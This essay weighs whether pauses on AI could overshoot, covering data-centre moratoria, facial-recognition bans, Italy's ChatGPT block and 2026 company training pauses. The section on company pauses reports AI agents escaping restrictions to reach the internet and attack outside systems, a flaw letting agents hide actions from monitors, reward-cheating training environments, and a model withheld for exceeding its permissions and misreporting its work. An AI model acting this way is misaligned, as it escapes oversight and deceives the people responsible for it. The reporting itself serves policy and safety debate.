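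Some data centres could go abroad. OpenAI and its partners announced a large site in Abu Dhabi in 2025, and Americans could still use AI models trained there. The federal government can limit this, because it controls exports of the most advanced chips. Days after the election, President Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas. If companies do build abroad, the backlash will have changed where they develop AI and who can inspect the sites more than it changed how fast AI develops.

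Even a real shortage of computing power might not delay the most advanced models first. Companies use the same kind of chips to train models and to answer customers' questions, so a company short of capacity could keep its training runs going by raising the price of its chatbot or limiting its use. Local opponents of data centres cannot control that choice. They could make everyday AI more expensive while doing little to delay superintelligence, which is close to the combination Mowshowitz feared from bad regulation.

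Local political incentives push towns to refuse too many data centres. A town that accepts one gets noise, some tax revenue and perhaps higher bills, while the benefits of AI go to users everywhere. Even if each town is right to refuse for its own sake, the country can end up with fewer data centres than its people would choose together. A town also shares the dangers of AI with everyone else, so its vote is a poor guide to whether the world should build more powerful systems.

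### What would mark escalation

The Maine towns' moratoria expire in early May 2027 unless the towns extend them. Extending one for a second 180 days to finish writing noise rules would be an ordinary delay, but renewing it after the rules were finished, with no new reason, would be a small case of the overshoot Bostrom described. Nottingham's one-year moratorium ends in September, and the chairman of its planning board has said the town could use the time to prepare a permanent ban.

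New York will be a more important test. State officials must hold a technical conference by the end of 2026 and publish proposals for connecting large users to the grid by 12 February 2027. If they finish the environmental study and keep the permits frozen, the pause will have continued after its stated purpose was met. Hochul would face some pressure to extend the freeze. In a September poll by Siena University, 63% of voters said they would not want a data centre near their part of the state even after the moratorium expired.

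A halt can also expand to cover smaller data centres without lasting longer. If Hochul signs the legislature's bill, New York's threshold will fall from 50 megawatts to 20. Maine's incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has said she would sign a ban, and her party has enlarged its majorities in the legislature. A constitutional amendment in Ohio would be harder to undo than a law in either state, because only another statewide vote could remove it, whatever later evidence showed about water or electricity.

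Restrictions might also spread from data centres to AI products, but Hochul, who campaigned on a data-centre moratorium, was still deciding case by case in November. On 24 November she signed a five-year ban on toys with built-in AI chatbots, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). Four days earlier she had vetoed a bill requiring AI systems to warn users that their answers may be wrong, although the legislature had passed it almost unanimously. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that she called it too inflexible, after trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it.

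A national halt would be the clearest sign of escalation, since it would leave developers no other state to move to. Democrats will control the new Congress, but Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers. Before then, the backlash is more likely to escalate through several of the largest states adopting long moratoria at once. In October, at least 15 states besides New York were considering a ban or moratorium, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Most such proposals fail, as Maine's did in April, so the number that become law in 2027 will be a better measure of the backlash than the number introduced.

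## Temporary stops on AI so far and how each ended

The data-centre votes stopped construction, but regulators, city councils and AI companies have also forbidden people to use certain AI programs or stopped the training of new models. These halts are closer to what Bostrom feared, although most were narrow and several lasted only weeks.

### Facial recognition and the police

The oldest cases concern facial recognition, software that matches a face on camera with photographs in a database. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for classifying a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The study didn't test the matching task police use the software for, but it helped make racial bias the main criticism of facial recognition as a whole. San Francisco banned its own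 police from using the technology in May 2019, and more than a dozen American cities followed.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced that police could not use its facial recognition program, Rekognition, for one year. It hoped Congress would use the time to pass suitable rules. Congress passed none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the halt until further notice, which was longer than it had promised but consistent with the halt's stated purpose.

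Amazon lost very little by pausing police use of its facial recognition software. One of its best-known police customers, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had been paying about $7 a month for it. Other companies kept selling to the police, including Clearview AI, whose head told the BBC in 2023 that American police had used its software nearly a million times.

Several of the legal bans were shorter. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022, with violent crime rising and the force short of officers, the council voted 4 to 2 to allow it for violent crimes. Virginia barred local police from using the software from July 2021 unless a later law permitted it. Legislators passed that law the following year, requiring an accuracy score of at least 98% in federal tests. California banned facial recognition in police body cameras for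 three years from January 2020, then let the ban lapse.

Police departments kept asking for the software, much as patients had asked for foetal tissue research. Some officers also got around the rules. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans officers had been receiving automatic alerts from a private camera network, which even the relaxed rules did not allow.

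### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that ChatGPT had leaked some users' information and did not check users' ages, and that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

The order set no end date, but on 12 April the regulator published a list of changes it wanted, most of them by the end of the month. For example, OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data and let them object to its use in training. It had until the autumn to introduce a full system for checking ages. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

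OpenAI could complete everything on this list within weeks, and the regulator did not demand proof that ChatGPT was safe. It lifted the block while some disputes were still unsettled, continued its investigation, and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI said it would appeal.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the block's effects by comparing the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. Italians could still reach the service because it was running normally in other countries, which would not be the case under a worldwide halt.

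### The six-month pause that nobody took

A week before Italy's order, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

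No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but the company continued other work. Six months after the letter, Google was training a rival to GPT-4, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, had launched his own AI company. We can learn from the letter how hard it is to start a pause that every competitor must join, but not whether such a pause would end, because nobody paused.

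Amodei still thinks the letter came too early. According to Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), Amodei argues that the models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compared studying alignment in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom prefers a late pause for a similar reason.

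### The company pauses of 2026

Most company pauses in 2026 followed a series of incidents in which AI agents got past their restrictions during tests or training and reached outside computer systems. Companies mainly stopped reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Anthropic later also delayed pretraining, the earlier and more expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from huge amounts of data.

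| What stopped | Announced length | Condition for resuming | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to its RL environments, April | None known | Tests and a new certificate for each environment | Ended after about a month |
| OpenAI: RL on the latest models meant for release, summer | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Safer research systems and wider monitoring | Resumed |
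| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run, summer | None | More evidence of alignment and stricter security | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments, August | None | New monitoring, or a manual review | Most had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, September | None | Stronger defences against escape | Resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Permanent for that version | None | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
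| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, November | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with security and alignment | Due to start in January |

None of these pauses stopped all of a company's work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest run was on hold. OpenAI also resumed its research in stages, moving safety and alignment projects into the new, more secure systems first.

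OpenAI was partly following a written rule. Its internal tests suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks with little human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's safety framework therefore required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. But OpenAI had written the framework itself and decided when it had met the requirements.

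By 1 September OpenAI considered Astra ready for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described a simulation of the evaluation during which agents had attacked Hugging Face. Researchers gave models extremely hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding computer systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model run without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This was encouraging evidence about Astra, but less than three weeks later another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training again.

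Anthropic's April freeze had the clearest exit condition. The company had been creating RL environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, faster than it could check them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as rewards that a model could win by cheating, and reinstated each one only after fixing it. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, privacy and reliability work, and set criteria for each team to meet before returning to its old job. Most teams had met their criteria by early summer.

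Even a clear condition depended on how well people applied it. Anthropic admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed genuine warnings about an environment as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. The company's review was too lenient, whereas Barnett feared a test that nobody could pass.

Only the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was permanent, and it affected a single version of one product. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model did not stay reliably within its permissions or report honestly on its own work, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). OpenAI could still train later models from the same base. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for the next Astra.

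### What has happened since October

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before restarting.

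Outsiders could confirm only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, had tested OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One flaw they found would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

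Anthropic's delay is longer than OpenAI's pauses. Amodei, who disclosed it in an essay on 30 November, says no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks would be about half its lead. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the time to move dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Smaller research projects have continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

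Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) cites a METR study that found AI help makes Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Losing all that help for 14 days would delay progress by about seven days, and losing it for 90 days would delay progress by about 45. The real delays would be shorter, because researchers could keep using older models.

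Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause has not stopped it from selling new products. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in the newsletter techtrenches.dev.

### Pressure for and against slowing down

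In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a well-known pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy had always let Anthropic revise its commitments if rivals did not match them, but many people had taken the pledge as binding.

Anthropic then stopped some of its training twice within the year, though no pledge required it to. The break-ins and the opinions of its staff seem to have mattered more than the written policy. Many of its employees and some of its senior leaders signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which workers at leading AI companies asked for more coordination on the speed of development.

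Amodei made a similar request in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking companies and governments to slow progress enough to gain an extra year or two for safety research. The Hugging Face attack and signs that AI was helping to build its own successors had alarmed him. But in November he called a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

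President Trump has refused to slow AI. In late September he promised never to "stifle" it and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". A White House official had said that OpenAI reported its August delay voluntarily. So the federal government neither ordered these pauses nor prevented them, and companies could stop whenever they were willing to accept the consequences.

The debate about slowing down has not stopped people from praising AI. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* begins with his hopes for AI in medicine, science and reducing poverty. Someone facing the taboo that Bostrom imagined would leave such hopes out. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complained that Amodei seems to feel obliged to open with them and asserts them instead of arguing for them.

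### Whether companies resume because they want to

Each finished pause ended when the company that started it decided it was ready. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a short pause means that executives were in a hurry or that engineers fixed the problem quickly.

*Same Song, New Ticker* makes the sceptical case well. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see it start, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The newsletter accepts that something was delayed. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, the company had already told investors that it was postponing pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble.

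Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced the delay. An index was adding the company that day, so funds had to buy the shares, and according to the newsletter, the essay may have had little to do with the rise. Still, a pause that does so little to put off investors is a weak test of what a company would give up for safety.

Other details suggest that safety work did affect the timing. At the end of August, Anthropic kept some high-risk environments closed although most were running again. OpenAI gave up a finished model and added lasting monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. As with the recombinant DNA moratorium, continuing precautions replaced the halt. The wish to resume probably explains why the pauses were short, while the safety work better explains which projects restarted first.

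Short pauses can also add up. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, and its two general pauses in training took up about 25 of the next 72 days. If every new model caused another incident and another pause, development could slow a good deal even if each pause were short. This would not in itself be overshoot, because each pause would have a new cause.

Better evidence may come in January. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. If it does so while its rivals pull ahead, the sceptics will find that harder to explain. Starting on schedule would be weak evidence, because Anthropic might simply have finished the work.

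### How far the stigma on facial recognition spread

The company pauses are weak evidence about stigma, since people kept using the companies' chatbots throughout. Facial recognition is better evidence because many opponents thought it wrong for the police to use it at all, however accurate it became. But the stigma mostly didn't spread beyond surveillance. Millions of people kept unlocking their phones with their faces, including in cities that had banned police from using similar software.

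The stigma also weakened at Facebook. In November 2021 the company shut down the system that recognised people in photographs and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion users. It cited public concern and unclear rules. Three years later its parent company, Meta, began testing facial recognition again for a purpose few people would object to, catching fraudulent advertisements that used celebrities' faces.

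Amazon's longer halt may have had as much to do with money as with shame. A company that earns a few dollars a month from a sheriff's office can respect a stigma for years, but OpenAI and Anthropic would lose their main business if they stopped developing AI. Companies would therefore resist a stigma on building superintelligence much more strongly than they resisted the one on facial recognition. The stigma might also be stronger, because people fear extinction more than a mistaken arrest.

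### What a government moratorium would add

These pauses were too short to test most of the fears about a long moratorium. At the rate of chip improvement that PauseAI quotes, a two-week pause creates an overhang of about 1% and a six-week pause about 3%. Nobody would hesitate to end a pause because of a jump that small. Workers afraid for their jobs also had no time to build a campaign to keep the training runs stopped.

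The people who decided to resume stood to profit, whereas officials ending a government moratorium would risk more blame for any harm that followed than for the benefits lost by keeping it. That imbalance makes regulators cautious. Facial recognition shows that legislators can reverse an AI ban, but those legislators could see neighbouring places using the software, and police officers asked them for it. A treaty covering every country would leave no neighbours to compare with, and none of the halts so far came close to that scope.

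Current public proposals differ in how easily they could become permanent. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would end automatically for each model, although Congress could later lengthen it. A few hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Unless such a limit rose on a fixed schedule, it would stay the same until decision-makers agreed to raise it.

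## How likely overshoot is, and why estimates differ

Estimates of the likelihood of a permanent AI pause rest mostly on judgement, because there is so little experience of such pauses. Several people gave estimates in the autumn of 2023.

Matthew Barnett gave the highest estimate, a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a world without them. Restrictions that were eventually lifted could still count.

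In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Mowshowitz considered a more extreme outcome, in which humanity never builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can match people at nearly every kind of thinking. He put the chance above 1%, and below 10% if AGI is not especially hard to build and civilisation does not wreck itself in some other way for at least a few decades. Neither Bostrom nor Bensinger gave a number. Bostrom called a permanent halt unlikely, but less unlikely than a year earlier. Bensinger thought underreaction "hugely more likely, and hugely more costly".

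Barnett's and Mowshowitz's estimates could both be right, because a ban that delays AI by 15 years counts toward Barnett's but not Mowshowitz's. If the true chances were 30% for Barnett's outcome and 5% for Mowshowitz's, and restrictions were the only reason AGI never arrived, about one in six long restrictions would be permanent.

Neither figure is an estimate of overshoot. Bostrom's own formula gives an optimal wait of more than ten years if the starting estimate of the danger is high enough. To turn Barnett's figure into a chance of overshoot, we would also need to know how often a long restriction does more harm than good. His estimate will also be hard to check, because nobody can observe when AI would have arrived without the restrictions.

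*Pause For Thought* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes an online debate between Barnett and David Manheim, who favours a pause while governments set up a regulator. Manheim came away mostly convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but he still doubted that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once everyone agreed it was irrelevant.

### Forecasts of treaties and pauses

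Questions on forecasting sites concern events that are easier to check. The table uses *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, *Forecasting AI Futures* and a newer question about a treaty to limit AGI, all from Metaculus, which pools its users' predictions. The other two figures are market prices, from Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* and Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*.

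| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2024 | The US and China are both party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 20% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 37% by 2040 |
| Metaculus | August 2025 | The same | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | The US and China sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030 | 5% |
| Manifold | March 2026 | The US and China sign an agreement restricting frontier AI research before 2027 | 6% |
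| Solflare | June 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI pauses any research, training or development for safety reasons before 2027 | 13% |

These forecasts are weak evidence of how likely a permanent ban is. A treaty that only monitored AI development would satisfy the broader Metaculus question, and even a treaty limiting AGI might expire after a few years. Only 29 people had answered the question about limiting AGI. All the forecasts also predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and Amodei's call for a slower pace.

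The Solflare price of 13% already looks too low. Two months later OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training, which seems to meet the market's rules. Events that unlikely do happen, so one surprise proves little about the traders' judgement. But the announcement shows that companies can become more willing to pause within weeks.

### When a pause serves a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a country might pause even while its rivals continued, which critics of a moratorium often deny. In the model, two countries each choose whether to pause or race. If the winner keeps control of its superintelligence, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both countries suffer a loss of C. A country that pauses takes every precaution, so its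 system is safe if it wins. A country that races is more likely to win, but its system has a 15% chance of causing catastrophe.

Suppose the countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence. If both race or both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. A country that races while its rival pauses has an 82% chance. With C at 3, the expected payoff from racing alone is 0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3), or about 0.33. The table shows one country's expected payoff for three values of C.

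| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics have in mind. When C is 3, each does best by copying its rival, so a joint pause is stable once both trust it. When C is 10, each should pause even if the other races. The best strategy changes when C reaches about 1.6 and again at about 8.9. If W drops to 0.7, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, because losing safely is less bad.

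When one country is far ahead, it may pause while its rival races. This happens at a cost of 3 if the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. The leader is likely to win anyway, so it has little reason to accept the extra danger, while the rival can hope to win only by accepting it.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, made a similar argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in March 2026. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have a reason to race if your rival is racing, but if your rival is holding back, racing would add 40 percentage points to your risk of extinction. Carlsmith warned that a country convinced its rival will cheat may cause the race it fears.

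Roussel and colleagues argue that a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. Most of their evidence, such as polls, open letters and the first international summit on AI safety, dates from 2023 and early 2024. Pew has found almost no change since then in the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though readers can check the mathematics themselves.

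The model can't be used to estimate how likely overshoot is, because it assumes that a joint pause has no downside and always ends with somebody building superintelligence safely. But we can add a chance that the pause never ends, and value a permanent pause at 0, the same as losing the race safely. If C is 3, a joint pause is still better than racing alone unless it has more than about a 35% chance of becoming permanent. If C is 10, a country would accept a pause even if it were certain to be permanent. So the governments most likely to agree to a pause also have the least reason to worry about whether it ends.

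### Why the chance to restrain AI may pass

Governments also need the means to stop AI, and *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) argues that they are losing them. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger's organisation, and is a different person from Matthew Barnett, who opposes an indefinite pause. Peter Barnett imagines a treaty that forbids training runs above a certain size, gathers AI chips into monitored data centres and restricts research that would make training cheaper.

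Peter Barnett lists 15 developments that could defeat such a treaty. Some concern hardware, such as smuggled chips that nobody can trace. Others would let developers train dangerous models with less computing power or on many small groups of chips. A company might also train such a model before the treaty exists. The rest are political and include growing public dependence on AI, lobbying by AI companies and a war between the United States and China. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible.

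He considers training a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so no country could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

As training methods improve, a treaty's limit on computing power would also have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to check smaller and smaller sites. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slower rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about 40 in five years. At the faster rate, the same drop would take about 16 months.

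Dependence on AI has a more gradual effect. As businesses, armies and ordinary people come to rely on it, the drawbacks of restraint become more visible. Peter Barnett would therefore let people keep using existing systems, which should make a halt easier to start and perhaps easier to sustain.

He says nobody will be able to tell beforehand when it becomes too late, so governments should start tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them now. But these tools would also help a government keep AI stopped after the danger had passed. Without such tools, most of the 15 developments make a permanent ban less likely, because they would weaken an existing ban as much as a new one. The two papers are therefore compatible. Governments may become more willing to stop AI while losing the ability to do so. A long worldwide halt is probably most likely if a frightening accident happens soon, while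 most chips are still in a few large data centres.

To gauge roughly how long a halt could last, Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. That rate might fall during a pause, or AI systems that do research might raise it. He thinks a large group of countries could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts they could do so for decades. He also thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but that restraints will be too imperfect to prevent it permanently.

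Carlsmith also identifies a reason why an international halt might be easier to start than to end. A national regulator can examine a company's secret methods and approve its next model without telling competitors. An international body would need staff from rival countries, and the United States would expect any secrets it submitted to reach China. Carlsmith sees this mainly as an obstacle to reaching an agreement. Countries could avoid the problem by agreeing only to stop, but they would then have no accepted way to approve new models later.

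### Whether AI can be both unstoppable and easily stopped

In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Mowshowitz complained of "whiplash" from hearing both that nobody can stop AI and that people might easily stop it for ever. He said some critics switch between these claims when convenient.

Someone can believe both that a halt would probably fail and that a successful one would be terrible. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose says a global pause that achieves its supporters' goals is unlikely. She also thinks that even if governments could impose one, enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny too much.

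But each objection weakens the other. If the chance of an effective worldwide halt is 5%, the chance of a permanent one cannot be higher than 5%, even if every temporary halt became permanent. A critic who thinks a permanent halt is more likely than that has to accept that a halt is more achievable. Mowshowitz's charge is therefore fair against anyone who treats both failure and permanence as almost certain, but not against Belrose's stated position.

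Matthew Barnett mostly avoids it too. His estimate of 10% to 50% includes fairly short restrictions, and he doubted that a much longer halt could hold without a worldwide police state. Some apparent contradictions also disappear once we ask who would stop. A pause might easily stop only the most careful countries. Somebody else would then still build superintelligence, and the harm would come from who built it.

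A reply to *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* objected that countries had mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a global dictatorship. This answers the fear of tyranny well, but does less to ease the fear that a pause could become permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and still applies, so international restraint can last for half a century without a police state.

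Alexander thought it silly to worry about a world dictatorship, because global treaties usually fail through weakness. But he pointed out that California has almost banned new housing without anyone setting out to, which people a century ago might have thought impossible without a police state. He found a decades-long AI pause implausible when he considered how it would work, but governments so often stop things just by making them difficult that he settled on "maybe".

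Matthew Barnett replied that a housing ban can tolerate exceptions, but a ban on AI in the United States fails if somebody can train the same system in Switzerland. This is a strong objection to the comparison, though it would be weaker if strict rules in a few rich countries left the rest of the world short of chips and research, which Alexander thought just possible.

### Culture, danger and the cost of waiting

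Bostrom's fear of a permanent halt depends partly on attitudes staying fixed for a very long time. Mowshowitz suspects that philosophers who study the far future assume this too readily. Matthew Barnett offered some evidence for Bostrom's side by pointing out that, decades after reunification, eastern Germans were still more likely than western Germans to vote for socialist politicians. But eastern Germany gave up its planned economy almost at once, so an attitude can survive without preserving the policy that went with it. Attitudes can also reverse, as when American support for nuclear power fell sharply and recovered within about ten years.

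For most of these people, how dangerous they think AI is matters more than culture. Manheim concluded from the 2023 debate that the two sides differed mainly in their predictions, not their values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause. He thought most of those who expected it to go badly were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. If so, good evidence would bring the sides closer and help end a pause, but a halt that also stopped safety research might prevent anyone from producing that evidence.

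People also disagree about how dangerous the world would be without superintelligence. Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. Without AI, he thought there was a more than 50% chance that within a century people would either be dead, probably from engineered diseases, or living in societies in steep decline. Carlsmith used a much lower figure for extinction and similar disasters from causes other than AI, 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century.

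Alexander's 50% chance, spread evenly over the century, is about 0.7% a year. A ten-year pause would then carry a background risk of about 7% on his figure and 1% on Carlsmith's. If the pause halved a 20% risk from AI, it would be worthwhile on either figure. A 50-year pause would carry a background risk of about 29% on Alexander's figure, which is more than the entire 20% risk from AI, but only about 5% on Carlsmith's. Whether that pause would be a disastrous overshoot or a reasonable precaution therefore depends on the background risk, which hardly anyone can estimate well. The comparison is rough, since Alexander counted social decline as well as extinction and expected the trouble to build over generations.

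A similar dispute affects Bostrom's calculation of the best delay for people now alive. He used a death rate of 2.5% a year. Carlsmith used 0.75%, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, though he had not fully worked out why the two figures differed. Changing only the death rate in Bostrom's formula to 0.75% raises the best delay at a 20% risk from eight months to about 11 years. Carlsmith's rate suits short pauses better because it matches the share of people who would die in the next few years, but Bostrom's becomes more realistic over several decades, as the people now alive grow old.

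Carlsmith concludes that if countries could start and stop a pause sensibly, several years of restraint would be worthwhile. To justify each extra year, the pause would need to cut the danger from AI by only 0.1 to 1 percentage points. But he criticises campaigners who would keep a pause until somebody proves AI safe or nearly every expert agrees that it is, because the danger of waiting would eventually exceed the remaining danger from AI.

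### What supporters of a pause reply

Holly Elmore, who leads protests for a pause, objected that *Pause For Thought* assumed by default that advanced AI would eventually arrive. She said that campaigners mostly wanted a long pause in which alignment research might succeed or good regulation might take shape, and that if alignment turned out to be impossible, people would at least still be alive. In that case a permanent halt would be the right policy, and its length would not be evidence of overshoot.

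People can also reverse a bad restriction after 50 years, unlike extinction. Carlsmith, who does not favour an indefinite halt, says that anyone who accepts that some dangers require restraint but still rejects it is in effect planning to die if those dangers are real. This seems to me the best reason to risk some overshoot. It does not justify a halt no matter how long it lasts, because another catastrophe could end civilisation during the wait, and many people alive today would die before a long halt ended.

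The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risks should oppose a pause. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* (2026) replies that supporters want one because they think milder policies, including Leicht's, are inadequate. It also rejects his description of a pause as redrawing the situation at random, arguing that the purpose is to gain time to improve it.

In a reply under *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, Leicht called this criticism fair and admitted that he had not developed the idea well. He explained that today's AI companies and their investors might not survive a pause, even if people could keep using existing AI. If he is right, a long pause would remove the people with the strongest motive to end it. It could then outlast its purpose for lack of opponents, as the ban on supersonic flight did.

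### Too strict and too lax at once

Bensinger said that when he imagines realistic futures in which humanity survives, society usually overreacts to some degree. This fits his view that underreaction is far more likely. Suppose that out of 100 possible futures, society underreacts in 70, gets things roughly right in 20 and overreacts in 10. If 60 of the futures with underreaction end in extinction, humanity survives in 40 futures, and society overreacted in a quarter of those. Survivors might then think overreaction had always been the more serious threat, even though underreaction was more likely to cause extinction.

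Some forecasters expect underreaction even after a disaster. The August 2025 copy of *Forecasting AI Futures* shows Metaculus users giving a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. Only 22 people had answered, and they had to guess what would count as insufficient.

Miles expects society to overreact and underreact at the same time. Suppose harmless uses of AI need a strictness of 2 out of 10 and dangerous ones need 8. A law that applies 5 to everything would get the average right but be too strict on the harmless uses and too lenient on the dangerous ones.

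American policy in 2026 partly fits his prediction. Several Ohio towns banned all large data centres, whether they would train frontier models or store hospital records. The White House accord is unenforceable, and compulsory audits in Illinois do not begin until 2028. The companies' own pauses are evidence against his prediction, because they held back the most capable models while people kept using ChatGPT. However, those pauses were voluntary and brief.

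A restriction that goes too far in one place and not far enough in another can also lead to underreaction. The essay *We're Not Ready* warned that campaigning for a pause might produce only a partial one. Governments might ban large training runs for a time but leave companies free to improve their methods and accumulate chips. If nothing terrible happened, people might decide the campaigners had "cried wolf", and governments might lift the ban. AI could then advance much faster than it would have without a pause, at a time when the public had stopped listening to warnings.
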